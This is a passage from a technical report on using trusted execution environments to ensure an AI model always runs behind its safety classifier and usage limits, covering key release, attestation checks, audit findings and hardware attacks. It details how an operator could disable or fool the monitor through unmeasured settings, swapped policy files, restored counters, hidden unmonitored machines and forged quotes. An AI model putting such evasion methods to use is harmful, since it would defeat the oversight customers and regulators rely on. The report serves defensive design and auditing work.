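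The classifier missed 46% of the unsafe content and flagged 11% of the safe content. Its precision would be far lower on a service where unsafe prompts are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were unsafe, a classifier with these error rates would flag 54 of them and about 11,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 200 flagged prompts would be unsafe.

Newer classifiers do much better on clear cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including general language models asked to act as classifiers. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful text, most with very few false alarms. The test deliberately left out borderline cases, so a company would probably get worse results in practice.

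Accuracy falls when users disguise harmful requests, for example by putting them in code or a story. Some systems caught most of these jailbreaks, but they also flagged many harmless requests written in the same style. Jailbreaks drawn as text art were the hardest to catch, with a median detection rate of 11.6%.

| Check | Test | Violations caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Jin and colleagues) | chatbot conversations | 54% | 11% |
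| Qwen3Guard (Waibl and colleagues) | plainly harmful prompts | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (Waibl and colleagues) | plainly harmful answers | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (Waibl and colleagues) | jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Lakera Guard (Waibl and colleagues) | jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| KNOX's judge (Duddu and colleagues) | disclosures under GDPR and HIPAA | 81.8–100% | 4–10% |

Guardrail code must be public for users to verify it, which makes this problem worse because a developer can then look for harmful answers that the guardrail approves. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that fools its guardrail and then offers valid proofs alongside bad advice. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

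Legal compliance is harder to judge than plainly harmful content. *Safety Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 was right about 48% of the time when deciding whether cases complied with the law, no better than guessing. General language models do better. In *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), those that answered directly were right in 87% to 92% of GDPR cases. But 76% of the cases were violations, so always answering "prohibited" would have scored 76%.

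Missing facts are a deeper difficulty. The models in *ContextLens* flagged nearly every case as missing a fact that could affect the verdict. For example, agreeing to a chatbot's terms might be valid consent from an adult but not from a child under 13 in the EU. KNOX's test cases were easier in this respect, because the compliant and non-compliant versions differed only in whether the recipient was permitted and whether the person had consented. A judge in a real service would often have to decide without either fact.

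### Which claims each system supports

| Claim | KNOX | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The check ran | Yes for tool calls and the judge, only indirectly for the kernel filters | Yes for the guardrail's code, but not for a classifier behind an outside API |
| The check covered everything | Yes for tool calls in a finished run, but not for calls inside tools or for abandoned runs | Only for the responses that come with a proof |
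| The check was right | Yes for exact matches with the plan, but the judge makes errors | No |

The example service could improve on both by running its classifier in the gateway's enclave, because the measurement can cover the classifier's weights as well as its code. For each answer, the gateway would sign the prompt, the answer, the customer's nonce and the classifier's verdict, and it would release nothing until it had saved the record. Customers would then have good evidence that the named classifier had approved each answer they received through the gateway. They would still need the classifier's error rates, preferably from an independent test on prompts like theirs, to judge how reliable that approval is.

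## Tying the model's decryption key to the monitor

A signed verdict protects only the customers who check it. The company could run the same model on another machine without the monitor and serve anyone who never asks for an attestation quote. To prevent this, it can encrypt the weights and have a key service release the decryption key only to an enclave whose measurement includes the monitor, so that an operator who removes the monitor can't decrypt the weights.

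In the example service, the monitor spans two enclaves. One holds the gateway and the classifier, and the other holds the runtime with a privileged layer beneath it. The key goes to the serving virtual machine, so the measured code there must accept prompts only from an approved gateway and send answers only to it. Otherwise, the operator could use a genuine serving image to obtain the key and then connect that image to a gateway without a classifier.

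### The exchange

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange in their reference design. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that stays in the key service. To load the model:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a key pair for this exchange only, and the hardware produces a quote that includes the public key.
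3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the quote and the wrapped data key.
4. The key service checks the quote's signature and looks for the measurement on its approved list.
5. If the measurement is there, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

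The host relays every message but never has the private key, so it cannot read the data key. Replaying an old quote doesn't help either, provided the enclave discards its private key after each exchange.

The data key controls where this model can run, but the operator could still give the enclave's runtime a different, unencrypted model. The monitor therefore also has to check the hash of whatever it loads.

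Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines an early design of this kind for its own models. A small trusted loader holds the decrypted weights and passes work to the accelerators. It accepts only programs signed by a build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A loader like this could supply the check on GPU programs that NVIDIA's software lacks. Anthropic also suggests that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before it runs the model. In this design, Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for the hypervisor and physical security.

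### Who can override the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

| Location | Who could override it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | the provider, and anyone who can edit the account's policies | none in engineering, since the provider may already support enclaves |
| A server that the model owner runs | the owner, and anyone who breaks into the server | storing keys safely and checking quotes correctly |
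| An enclave | whoever can get new code approved | keeping the key through a restart |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient and the easiest to override. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit one policy to grant themselves access, and decrypt them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly want to protect a model's owner from a cloud provider, so letting the owner control the key server is reasonable. In the example service, however, customers are not sure they can trust the owner. An owner that controls the key server can release the key to an image without a monitor at any time.

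The example service therefore needs a key service that runs in an enclave or is run by an outside body. Anthropic is exploring independent key servers, run by parties that check the trusted code themselves. A company reluctant to give an outsider its key k could split it into two random-looking shares, k₁ and k₂, with k = k₁ ⊕ k₂, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Neither share alone reveals anything about k. The company and an auditor would each hold one share and release it only to an approved enclave.

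An enclave is the strictest place to keep the key, because the key can be created there and never leave. But some confidential virtual machines have no private storage that survives a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the enclave running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, though this complicates the engineering. If every copy of that enclave failed at once, the key would be lost and the company would need another copy of the weights.

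### Copies made before encryption

The scheme's main weakness is any unencrypted copy of the weights. Training normally produces one, and a company that keeps it, even in a forgotten backup, can load it on any machine without requesting a key from the key service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two remedies. The company can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the plaintext weights after encrypting them, or it can train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights there. With the first remedy, the company would struggle to prove to an outsider that no plaintext remains, because it could have made a copy beforehand. Training inside an enclave would give better evidence, but it requires a confidential system large enough for training. Neither remedy helps with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the plaintext.

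### What the measurement must cover

The key service bases its decision on the measurement, so the operator can change anything the measurement leaves out.

| Item | What the operator could do if the measurement omitted it |
|---|---|
| Monitor and gateway code | remove the call to the classifier |
| Kernel | disable the filters on system calls |
| Settings | switch the classifier off with a flag |
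| Launch arguments | start the machine in a debugging mode |
| Classifier weights | substitute a classifier that allows everything |
| Policy file | raise the token cap or add an exemption |

The hardware can hash part of this and leave the rest for software to check. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a chain of checks for a service that runs AI features on private messages. AMD's security processor hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's launch arguments and a small starting file system. A program in the starting file system checks the main file system against a stored hash. Software in the main file system then checks the GPU and the remaining packages.

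Meta's packages include model weights and system prompts, which can change without a new base image. The enclave lists the packages' hashes in a bundle and includes the bundle's hash in the quote. If the example service did this for its classifier and policy file, the key service would have to check the bundle as well as the launch measurement.

A hash can also cover too little of a file or folder. Gloria Z warns against hashing a model too early in loading. For example, if the runtime converts 16-bit weights to 8-bit ones after the check, the hash does not cover the weights the model uses.

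### What auditors found at WhatsApp

Meta's WhatsApp Private Processing service can summarise a user's unread messages, and Meta designed it so that its staff cannot read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the service. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of them high severity. The audit was about privacy, but many of the omissions it found would also let an operator disable a monitor.

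In the clearest case, the virtual machine read configuration files at start-up from a disk image that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before anything else. An insider could put a malicious library on the disk under a harmless-looking name, set LD_PRELOAD to its location, and run code with full privileges, and the attestation would still pass. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters from a short list of safe characters.

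The ACPI tables, which describe a virtual machine's hardware to its operating system, were another problem. They can contain small programs, which the kernel runs at start-up. The hypervisor supplied the tables after the measurement, so it could add a false device whose program read or changed memory. Hess and colleagues tested this by making such a program write a chosen value to a chosen address. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the tables with a hash in the launch measurement.

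Even a correct check has no effect if the service can start after the check fails. The virtual machine checked packages against a public log, but when Hess and colleagues altered a package, the check failed and the main service started anyway. The start-up configuration ran the check before the service but didn't require the check to succeed. Meta added that requirement, and the service no longer starts if the check fails.

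| Omission | What an insider could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No nonce in the quote | steal one enclave key and impersonate the enclave indefinitely | quotes include a random number from each connection |
| Firmware version read only from the quote | run old, compromised firmware that reports a newer version | the app compares the version with AMD's certificate |
| No check of which processor signed | sign with a key extracted from any AMD processor | partial: Meta logs the certificates of its processors |
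| No check of which log listed an image | register a malicious image in an unmonitored test log | the app accepts only trusted logs |
| No expiry date on images | run an old image with a known flaw | images expire after three weeks |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | attach a GPU that exposes the data | the machine checks the GPU before the service starts |
| File names left out of a folder's hash | make the service use the wrong file | none at the time of the review |

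The file-name problem would affect a folder of policies too. Suppose the example service's folder contains a strict policy in "policy" and a lenient one in "test-policy". The system hashes each file and then hashes the results in alphabetical order of file name:

H(H(strict) ‖ H(lenient)).

If the operator renames the strict file "ignored" and the lenient one "policy", the order of the contents stays the same, and so does the hash. The monitor now loads the lenient policy. Including each file's name in the hash would prevent this.

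Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. Two of those four, the check on processors and the lack of reproducible builds, were of high severity. The remaining eight problems were of low or informational severity.

Many of the findings are attack scenarios that the auditors did not fully carry out, and they did not test physical attacks. But the scenarios involving settings, hardware tables and skipped checks don't require breaking AMD's encryption. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure each input or treat it as hostile. It adds that negative testing, or feeding a system bad inputs to see whether it refuses them, could have caught many of the problems. For the example service, a developer could alter each item in the measurement table above, one at a time, and confirm that the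 key service withholds the key.

### Changes after launch

Even a complete launch measurement covers only the machine's state at launch. Registers that software can add to but not reset, such as the TDX registers that could record KNOX's kernel filters, could extend it. The monitor would load its policy, add the policy's hash to a register and only then ask for the key, which the key service would release only if the register had the expected value. After receiving the key, the monitor could add a marker to the register. Software that later took over the machine could not remove the marker, so it could not produce a quote that the key service would accept.

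Registers cannot revoke a key that the enclave already has. If the policy changes later, the next quote can reveal the change, but the model will already be running.

A read-only file system stops programs and settings from changing on disk. But the operator's host supplies the disk, so checking it once at start-up is not enough if the machine keeps reading from it. The Linux feature dm-verity checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes whenever the machine reads it. Alternatively, the machine can copy the whole file system into private memory and check the copy.

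Gloria Z describes another remedy from Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference. Tinfoil's launch measurement covers a configuration file and the first program to run. That program enforces the configuration, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the hardware-signed report. The report is therefore evidence that measured code applied the intended settings.

None of these methods detects an attacker who exploits the kernel and changes a program in memory. Restarting a virtual machine removes changes that exist only in memory, and Meta regularly restarts all its virtual machines for this service.

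### Checking the loaded model again

A monitor can also keep checking the model while it runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this on phones and similar devices, where a reseller might replace the manufacturer's model. The method adjusts each layer slightly so that its response to secret inputs contains a hidden signature. The model runs outside the enclave, but after every 100 tokens the enclave copies in a few randomly chosen layers and tests their signatures. If any test fails, the device blocks the model.

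Suppose the model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and each check samples k. The chance of escaping r checks is

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a model with 36 layers, of which the attacker has altered four, a check of four layers misses the change 61% of the time. Ten checks, over 1,000 tokens, miss it only 0.7% of the time. An attacker who altered just one layer would escape ten checks 31% of the time, but would almost certainly fail within a hundred.

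The checks slowed each token by about 8–9% on average, while running the whole model inside the enclave made each token roughly six to seven times slower.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy. The operating system has to report correctly which memory the model uses, or an attacker could keep an approved copy for the checks and run a different one. A confidential virtual machine has a measured kernel, which partly justifies the assumption, but only until someone exploits that kernel. A signature is also weaker evidence than a hash, because an attacker who learned the secret inputs might alter a layer without changing its signature.

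The example service could combine the random sampling with exact hashes. Reading all the weights back from the GPUs takes about two seconds. If the monitor divided each GPU's share into 100 blocks and hashed five at random, a check would take about a tenth of a second. The chance of missing a single altered block would be 95% for one check, falling to 0.6% over a hundred checks. The monitor would also have to use the addresses in each launch to confirm that the GPU programs were using the memory it had checked.

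### Restoring an old copy

The token cap depends on a count that must survive a restart. The gateway can encrypt its table of counts and save it on the operator's disk. The operator cannot read or edit the file but can keep an old copy.

Suppose a customer's cap is 1,000,000 tokens a day. The saved count is 200,000 at 10 a.m. and 950,000 by 4 p.m. If the operator then restarts the gateway with the morning's file, the gateway accepts it, because the file is genuine and encrypted by the gateway itself, and allows the customer another 800,000 tokens. The operator can repeat this as often as it likes. It can also start two gateways from the same file, each of which will allow the rest of the cap.

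A trusted counter, a number that can only increase and that the operator cannot reset, prevents both. The gateway proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a new file containing the counts and the counter's next value, and keeps the old file.
2. It raises the counter.
3. It releases the tokens.

At startup, the gateway accepts only a file whose number matches the counter, so it now rejects the morning's file. If two gateways start from the same file, the first to raise the counter makes the other's file out of date. A crash between writing the file and raising the counter can leave two files with the same number, so the trusted store should also record the hash of the latest file.

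The counter could be in a tamper-resistant chip, in several enclaves on different machines, or with the outside party that signs permits for the service to continue. If the outside party held it, each update would have to cross the network.

Updating the counter for every token would require 10,000 updates a second. The gateway can instead charge a customer for 1,000 tokens before releasing the first of them, which reduces the rate to about ten updates a second. If there is a crash, the customer may lose some of those tokens but never receives extra ones.

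Meta avoids most of this problem by storing nothing. The user's app sends the whole conversation with each request, so Meta has no old copy to restore. A token count could not work that way, because a customer near the cap would have a reason to send an old count.

The cap also needs a reliable clock, which Meta's design provides. AMD's processors give the virtual machine a timer that the hypervisor cannot influence, and the machine sets its date at start-up from an authenticated time server.

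### Reproducible builds and release logs

Customers need reproducible builds to connect the hashes on the key service's approved list to source code. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step must be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling its container and packaging the enclave image.

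Hess and colleagues describe an attack that could otherwise succeed. At the time of their audit, a Meta developer compiled the bootloader by hand. In their scenario, a developer changes the bootloader to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash, and the altered version still passes every normal test. The developer then tries about four billion (2³²) variants of a malicious start-up file until one matches those four bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each component comes from, which makes such a change harder to hide inside the company. Outsiders still could not reproduce the images when Hess and colleagues reviewed the fixes.

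Cohere's *Security Model*, for a commercial service that runs models in enclaves, describes an open-source, reproducible pipeline that builds the virtual machine's image and registers its measurements. Some of the hardware vendor's firmware and the cloud platform's components remain closed. Attestation shows which version of this closed code is running, but customers cannot inspect the code itself.

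A public release log addresses a different risk, that a company might build a special image for one customer. The customer's software refuses any image that is not in the log, so the company has to leave a public record of every image it uses. This gives researchers a chance to find a bad release, though it does not prevent one.

Companies differ in how much they publish:

- **Apple** runs Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too large for its devices. In 2024 it promised to publish every production image within 90 days of adding it to the log, according to a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase. Users' devices can check a server's measurements against the log, Converge Digest reports. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the system to Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, and keeps the requirement that outsiders can verify it. Google Cloud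 adds that the two companies built an open-source host stack for this purpose.
- **Google** relied on an outside audit when it released its own service, Private AI Compute. Google described deeper independent verification as part of its roadmap. NCC Group (2025) spent 85 person-days reviewing the system and another 15 preparing a public summary.
- **Meta** makes its programs available to eligible researchers when it updates the service. It may hold some back, typically for no more than 90 days, if they contain security fixes that vendors have not yet disclosed. It publishes only hashes of its model weights and system prompts. Cloudflare keeps the log.

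An audit like NCC Group's can examine a design in depth but covers only one period, whereas a log can cover every later release if someone inspects the images.

Meta's log is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains. Some other logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which lets anyone check that new entries have not replaced old ones. With Meta's log, users have to trust Cloudflare not to replace old entries. Hess and colleagues noted this reliance on one honest party, and Meta replied that an attacker would need both Meta and Cloudflare to cooperate.

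For the example service, publishing a hash of the classifier's weights would show that every customer gets the same classifier.

### Updating the monitor

Every change to the monitor produces a new measurement, which the key service must approve before the model can run. Whoever controls that approval can also approve an image with no classifier. Hess and colleagues recommended that publishing an image at Meta require two engineers, one from each of two independent teams. This protects Meta from a single dishonest employee, but customers who don't trust Meta need a signature from outside the company.

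The example service's key service could accept a new measurement only if:

- both the company and an outside reviewer have signed it
- the source code and measurement have been in the public log for a set time, such as a week
- its version number is higher than the last one's.

The same rules have to apply to the key service's own code. If the company alone could update the key service, it could remove the rules and then approve anything. The old key service should therefore check the new version's quote and signatures before handing it the wrapping key. The key service's list of approved monitors also needs a trusted counter, because an operator could otherwise restore an old list and make old monitors acceptable again.

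A waiting period is a problem when the update fixes a security flaw, because publishing the fix early may reveal the flaw to attackers. Hess and colleagues suggest that when Meta cannot publish an image promptly, an independent reviewer should examine it and publicly vouch for it. The example service could waive the waiting period if a reviewer does the same for its update, but it should always require the outside signature. If the reviewer is unavailable, the service can stop until the fix is approved.

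The key service also has to remove the flawed version from its list. Otherwise, the operator could start the old monitor, obtain the key and exploit the known flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

Removing an entry does not affect enclaves that already hold the key, so the gateway should also refuse to use them. Meta's app rejects any image on a signed list of withdrawn software. Meta publishes the list every three hours, and each signature expires after 24 hours, so an operator that withholds a new list can keep using a withdrawn image for at most about a day. If the operator extracts the weights in that time, it has a plaintext copy that the key service cannot control.

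## Checking the evidence and what it leaves uncovered

A customer of the example service would leave most of the verification to software, but someone has to decide what that software accepts. The customer's app needs to check only the gateway's quote, because the gateway checks the serving virtual machine, which checks its GPUs. An auditor could ask for every quote directly. The checks run in this order:

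| Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| 1. The quote contains the verifier's random challenge and the key of this connection | The quote is old, or it comes from an enclave that is not at the other end of the connection |
| 2. The CPU's signature leads back to Intel or AMD through valid certificates | Anyone could have signed the quote, or the maker has withdrawn the key |
| 3. The reports of all eight GPUs lead back to NVIDIA and show confidential mode switched on | The operator may be able to read prompts or weights on at least one GPU |
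| 4. The firmware includes every fix in the makers' current advisories | The operator may be able to exploit a published flaw |
| 5. The measurement matches an image that auditors have built from source code | The operator has loaded code that nobody outside has read |
| 6. The policy's hash matches the published policy | The audited monitor applies different rules, such as a higher token cap |
| 7. The decision log has a signed verdict for every answer, and its latest hash matches a copy kept outside | The company has lost, changed or left out records |

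The first six checks come before the customer sends a prompt, and a failure in any of them should end the connection. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the client for its encrypted service refuses to connect after such a failure. Some failures will be innocent, for example when the company releases an update an hour before the auditors publish its hash. But the customer cannot tell this from an attack, so the software should refuse the connection either way.

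Customers and auditors check the log after the model has answered. A customer can check only the records of their own conversations, so an auditor has to check the rest. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that keep attestation certificates over time, so an auditor can later establish what code ran on a given day. If the decision log has entries for a day on which no approved image produced an attestation quote, something other than an approved image wrote them.

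### Weak points in the checks

Including the connection's key in the quote is necessary but may not be enough, because a quote identifies software and not a particular server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attacks that divert a connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding a quote to a connection, and none prevented this. Meta's WhatsApp service was among the systems affected.

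The GPU check depends on the CPU check. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the attestation of an Intel CPU and then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A GPU report is therefore useful only when trustworthy code in a genuine CPU enclave has requested it from the GPU that will do the work.

Firmware versions need constant attention. Intel (2026) issued high-severity advisories for its TDX module, the firmware that manages TDX virtual machines, on 10 February and 11 August. A verifier still using a list of acceptable versions from July would have kept accepting machines with the August flaws. The verifier's own software can also be at fault. Intel disclosed on 11 August that its library for checking quotes could return too little detail for a customer to judge a platform's security.

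AMD derives each processor's signing key partly from its firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware cannot pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind these keys from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign as any firmware version. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator should probably reject Milan processors altogether.

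The measurement covers different software on different clouds, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares three of them. On Microsoft's Azure, the main TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software. The customer's operating system is measured separately, through a virtual security chip that this layer manages. Google publishes its firmware as a signed binary without the source code, so a verifier can confirm that the binary is the one Google intended but cannot rebuild it. Amazon's Nitro is the simplest to check, with one signature that leads back to Amazon. In all three, even an auditor who has read every line of the monitor still depends on the cloud provider for the code beneath it.

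Some verifiers hand the checking to a service. Cohere, for example, uses Intel Trust Authority, which appraises the evidence independently of Cohere. But on a server with Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and judges whether the chip's evidence is sound.

### The machine next door

Even if every check passes, the quote covers only one enclave. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring. The two machines are isolated from each other, so the monitor in the first cannot detect the second.

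This hardly affects a customer who checks every connection, since their prompts go to the enclave that passed the check. It matters a great deal to a regulator, who wants to know whether the company serves the model to anyone without the controls. Gloria Z wants a company's declarations of its AI work to be accurate, compliant with the policy, and complete. Attestation helps with accuracy and compliance but does little for completeness.

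Her estimate of the consequences, from June 2026, imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The operator attests to 99% of the work and hides the rest:

10,000 × 1% × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

The strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Gloria Z was a fellow, is 10²⁴ operations. She rounds the time the hidden GPUs would need to reach it to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. It assumes the GPUs never idle. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need about 289 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same GPUs more than three years even at full speed.

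Serving a model in secret takes less hardware than training one in secret. A hundred GPUs could run twelve unmonitored copies of the example service, and one B200 has enough memory for the model. As Ansari notes, the legal thresholds apply only to training compute, not to inference, so a regulator that enforced only those thresholds would have no reason to look for these copies.

Key release, in which a key service decrypts the weights only for an enclave that includes the monitor, closes the gap in one situation:

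| Situation | Can someone run the model without the monitor? |
|---|---|
| Only encrypted copies exist, and an outside body controls the key service | Not without breaking an enclave or the key service |
| The operator owns the model and controls the key service | Yes, by approving an image without the monitor |
| Someone kept or stole an unencrypted copy | Yes |
| The weights are open | Yes, and anyone can |
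| The operator switches to another model | Yes, because the key protects only the weights it encrypts |

Key release is therefore much weaker against the company that trained the model than against an operator that never had the plaintext, such as a cloud provider or a company that rents the model.

### Looking for undeclared work

Several proposed methods are meant to detect the second machine from outside. Compute accounting compares the work a chip has done with the work its operator has declared. Processors' existing performance counters could supply the data, but Gloria Z cites an attack that used such counters to recover secrets from an enclave. A chip could also enforce a licence for a fixed number of operations. This would be more useful than another monitor inside the enclave, because the operations of every virtual machine on the chip would count towards the same limit.

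Power metering would have to be precise to find 1% of the work. If each GPU draws 700 watts, the 10,000 GPUs draw 7 megawatts and the hundred hidden ones draw 70 kilowatts. A meter can be that accurate, but the auditor would also have to predict to within 1% how much power the data centre should use for the declared workloads. Training and inference have different patterns of power use and network traffic, so metering is more likely to expose a training run disguised as serving. Gloria Z is unsure how fine a distinction these signals allow.

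Network metering has similar limits. The example service sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second, and twelve hidden copies would together send about half a megabyte a second, which is easy to miss in a large data centre's traffic. Requiring all traffic to leave through an attested gateway would work better than measuring volume, provided inspectors could confirm there were no other cables.

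Random recomputation tests whether the declared work is genuine. In one scheme that Gloria Z describes, encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and the auditor selects packets at random. The operator must show that each packet belongs to an earlier commitment and then reproduce the computation inside an enclave, where the auditor never reads the data. If a fraction f of the declarations are false and the auditor tests k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

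1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of declarations are false, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an operator could overstate the compute used by every job by 1%, and detecting that would require each test to measure compute to within 1%. The sample also excludes any work the operator never declared.

In a memory challenge, a GPU must complete a calculation that it can finish in time only if the approved weights are already in its memory. This would expose a GPU that had swapped in another model. In the example service, however, each GPU's share of the weights is 17.5 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Passing the challenge would show that the weights were present but would not rule out forbidden content in the other 62.5 GB.

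When these methods are used together, an operator who gives a false account must keep it consistent across power, traffic, memory and recomputed results, which is a real obstacle for a company with many employees who might talk. None of the methods yet gives a tight upper limit on undeclared work, and Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled design. The methods also assume a known data centre, so they would not detect a chip in an undeclared building.

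### Attacks on the memory bus

All seven checks assume that the enclave hardware works. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks on the memory bus, the connection between a processor and its memory chips. All four require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD had already put this kind of attack out of scope before the most recent one, DDRop.

| Attack | Products | What the researchers obtained | Reported cost | In scope for the makers? |
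|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | a signing key and forged quotes | under $1,000 | no |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | access to data in SGX enclaves, and hidden backdoors in SEV-SNP virtual machines | $50 | no |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, forged quotes, and keys from software in an AMD virtual machine | under $1,000 | no |
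| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | forged TDX quotes and the contents of a TDX virtual machine | $159 in parts | no, on their earlier statements |

The results for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and those for Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues showed that this was far too high. The $159 figure in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) excludes labour and development. *DDRop* also reports that a single brief visit to the server is enough.

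Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to assign the 2025 findings a vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, and leaves Intel's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD does sometimes go further than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, released in December 2025, for a different flaw that also needs physical access.

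Software cannot fix the underlying weakness in current chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeons helps against attacks like Battering RAM and would stop DDRop from exposing another customer's virtual machine. Even with the mode on, though, an attacker can use DDRop to forge a quote for their own machine.

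The weakness comes from the same change that made it practical to monitor a large model in an enclave. Intel gave up SGX's tree of hashes to make room for workloads like the 140 GB of weights, but without the tree the processor cannot tell whether encrypted data is current. This makes the evidence easier to forge for anyone who can reach the memory.

A newer attack on AMD's processors needs no device on the memory bus. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, from a team at ETH Zurich. The team read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and made a malicious machine report the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker must control the server's hypervisor and BIOS and have a device such as a graphics card, as an operator would. The team tested one EPYC 9135 processor and did not say what the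 attack costs. They argue that Mior falls within AMD's threat model, in which the BIOS is explicitly untrusted. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to send server makers the full package only in December. Until a server has the fix, its operator can forge its quotes, so a strict verifier has to refuse a server that a lenient one would accept.

Side-channel attacks infer data from timing or patterns of memory use, and usually need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host could infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines. Intel leaves it to the software inside the virtual machine to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* classes such techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Skyfall, disclosed alongside Mior, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine on an AMD EPYC server,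 though the researchers had altered its kernel to make this easier. AMD has issued microcode for Skyfall. None of these accounts gives a cost.

### Why a leaked signing key is worse than leaked data

An attacker who reads one customer's prompts from an enclave does serious harm, but only to the data on that machine. A stolen signing key lets its holder produce valid quotes for any software on any computer, even one with no enclave. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that each SGX processor has its own key, so a leak compromises only one processor's identity. But a verifier cannot tell whether the key behind a quote has leaked, a problem Keysight calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

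If the operator of the example service obtained one processor's signing key, it could forge a quote with the approved measurement, policy hash and challenge, and the key service would send it the key to the weights. The operator would then have a plaintext copy of the weights and could run the model outside an enclave. Customers who connected to this unmonitored server would also receive forged quotes, and their software would report that the classifier was in place. Revoking the processor's certificate would stop new forgeries but would not recover the weights, and nobody would know to revoke it until the theft was discovered.

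Monitoring is therefore more fragile than privacy here. A single forged attestation quote completely breaks the guarantee that a model never runs without its monitor, while an enclave that leaks occasionally still protects most users' data most of the time.

The main remedy is to accept quotes only from known processors in known places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects that use enclaves are adopting this approach, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers ways to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre. Intel has published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a given processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers it the most important upcoming development, but the tools for it had not shipped. A key service that accepted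 only listed processors would at least make a thief's task harder, since the stolen key would have to come from one of them.

### The makers' own keys

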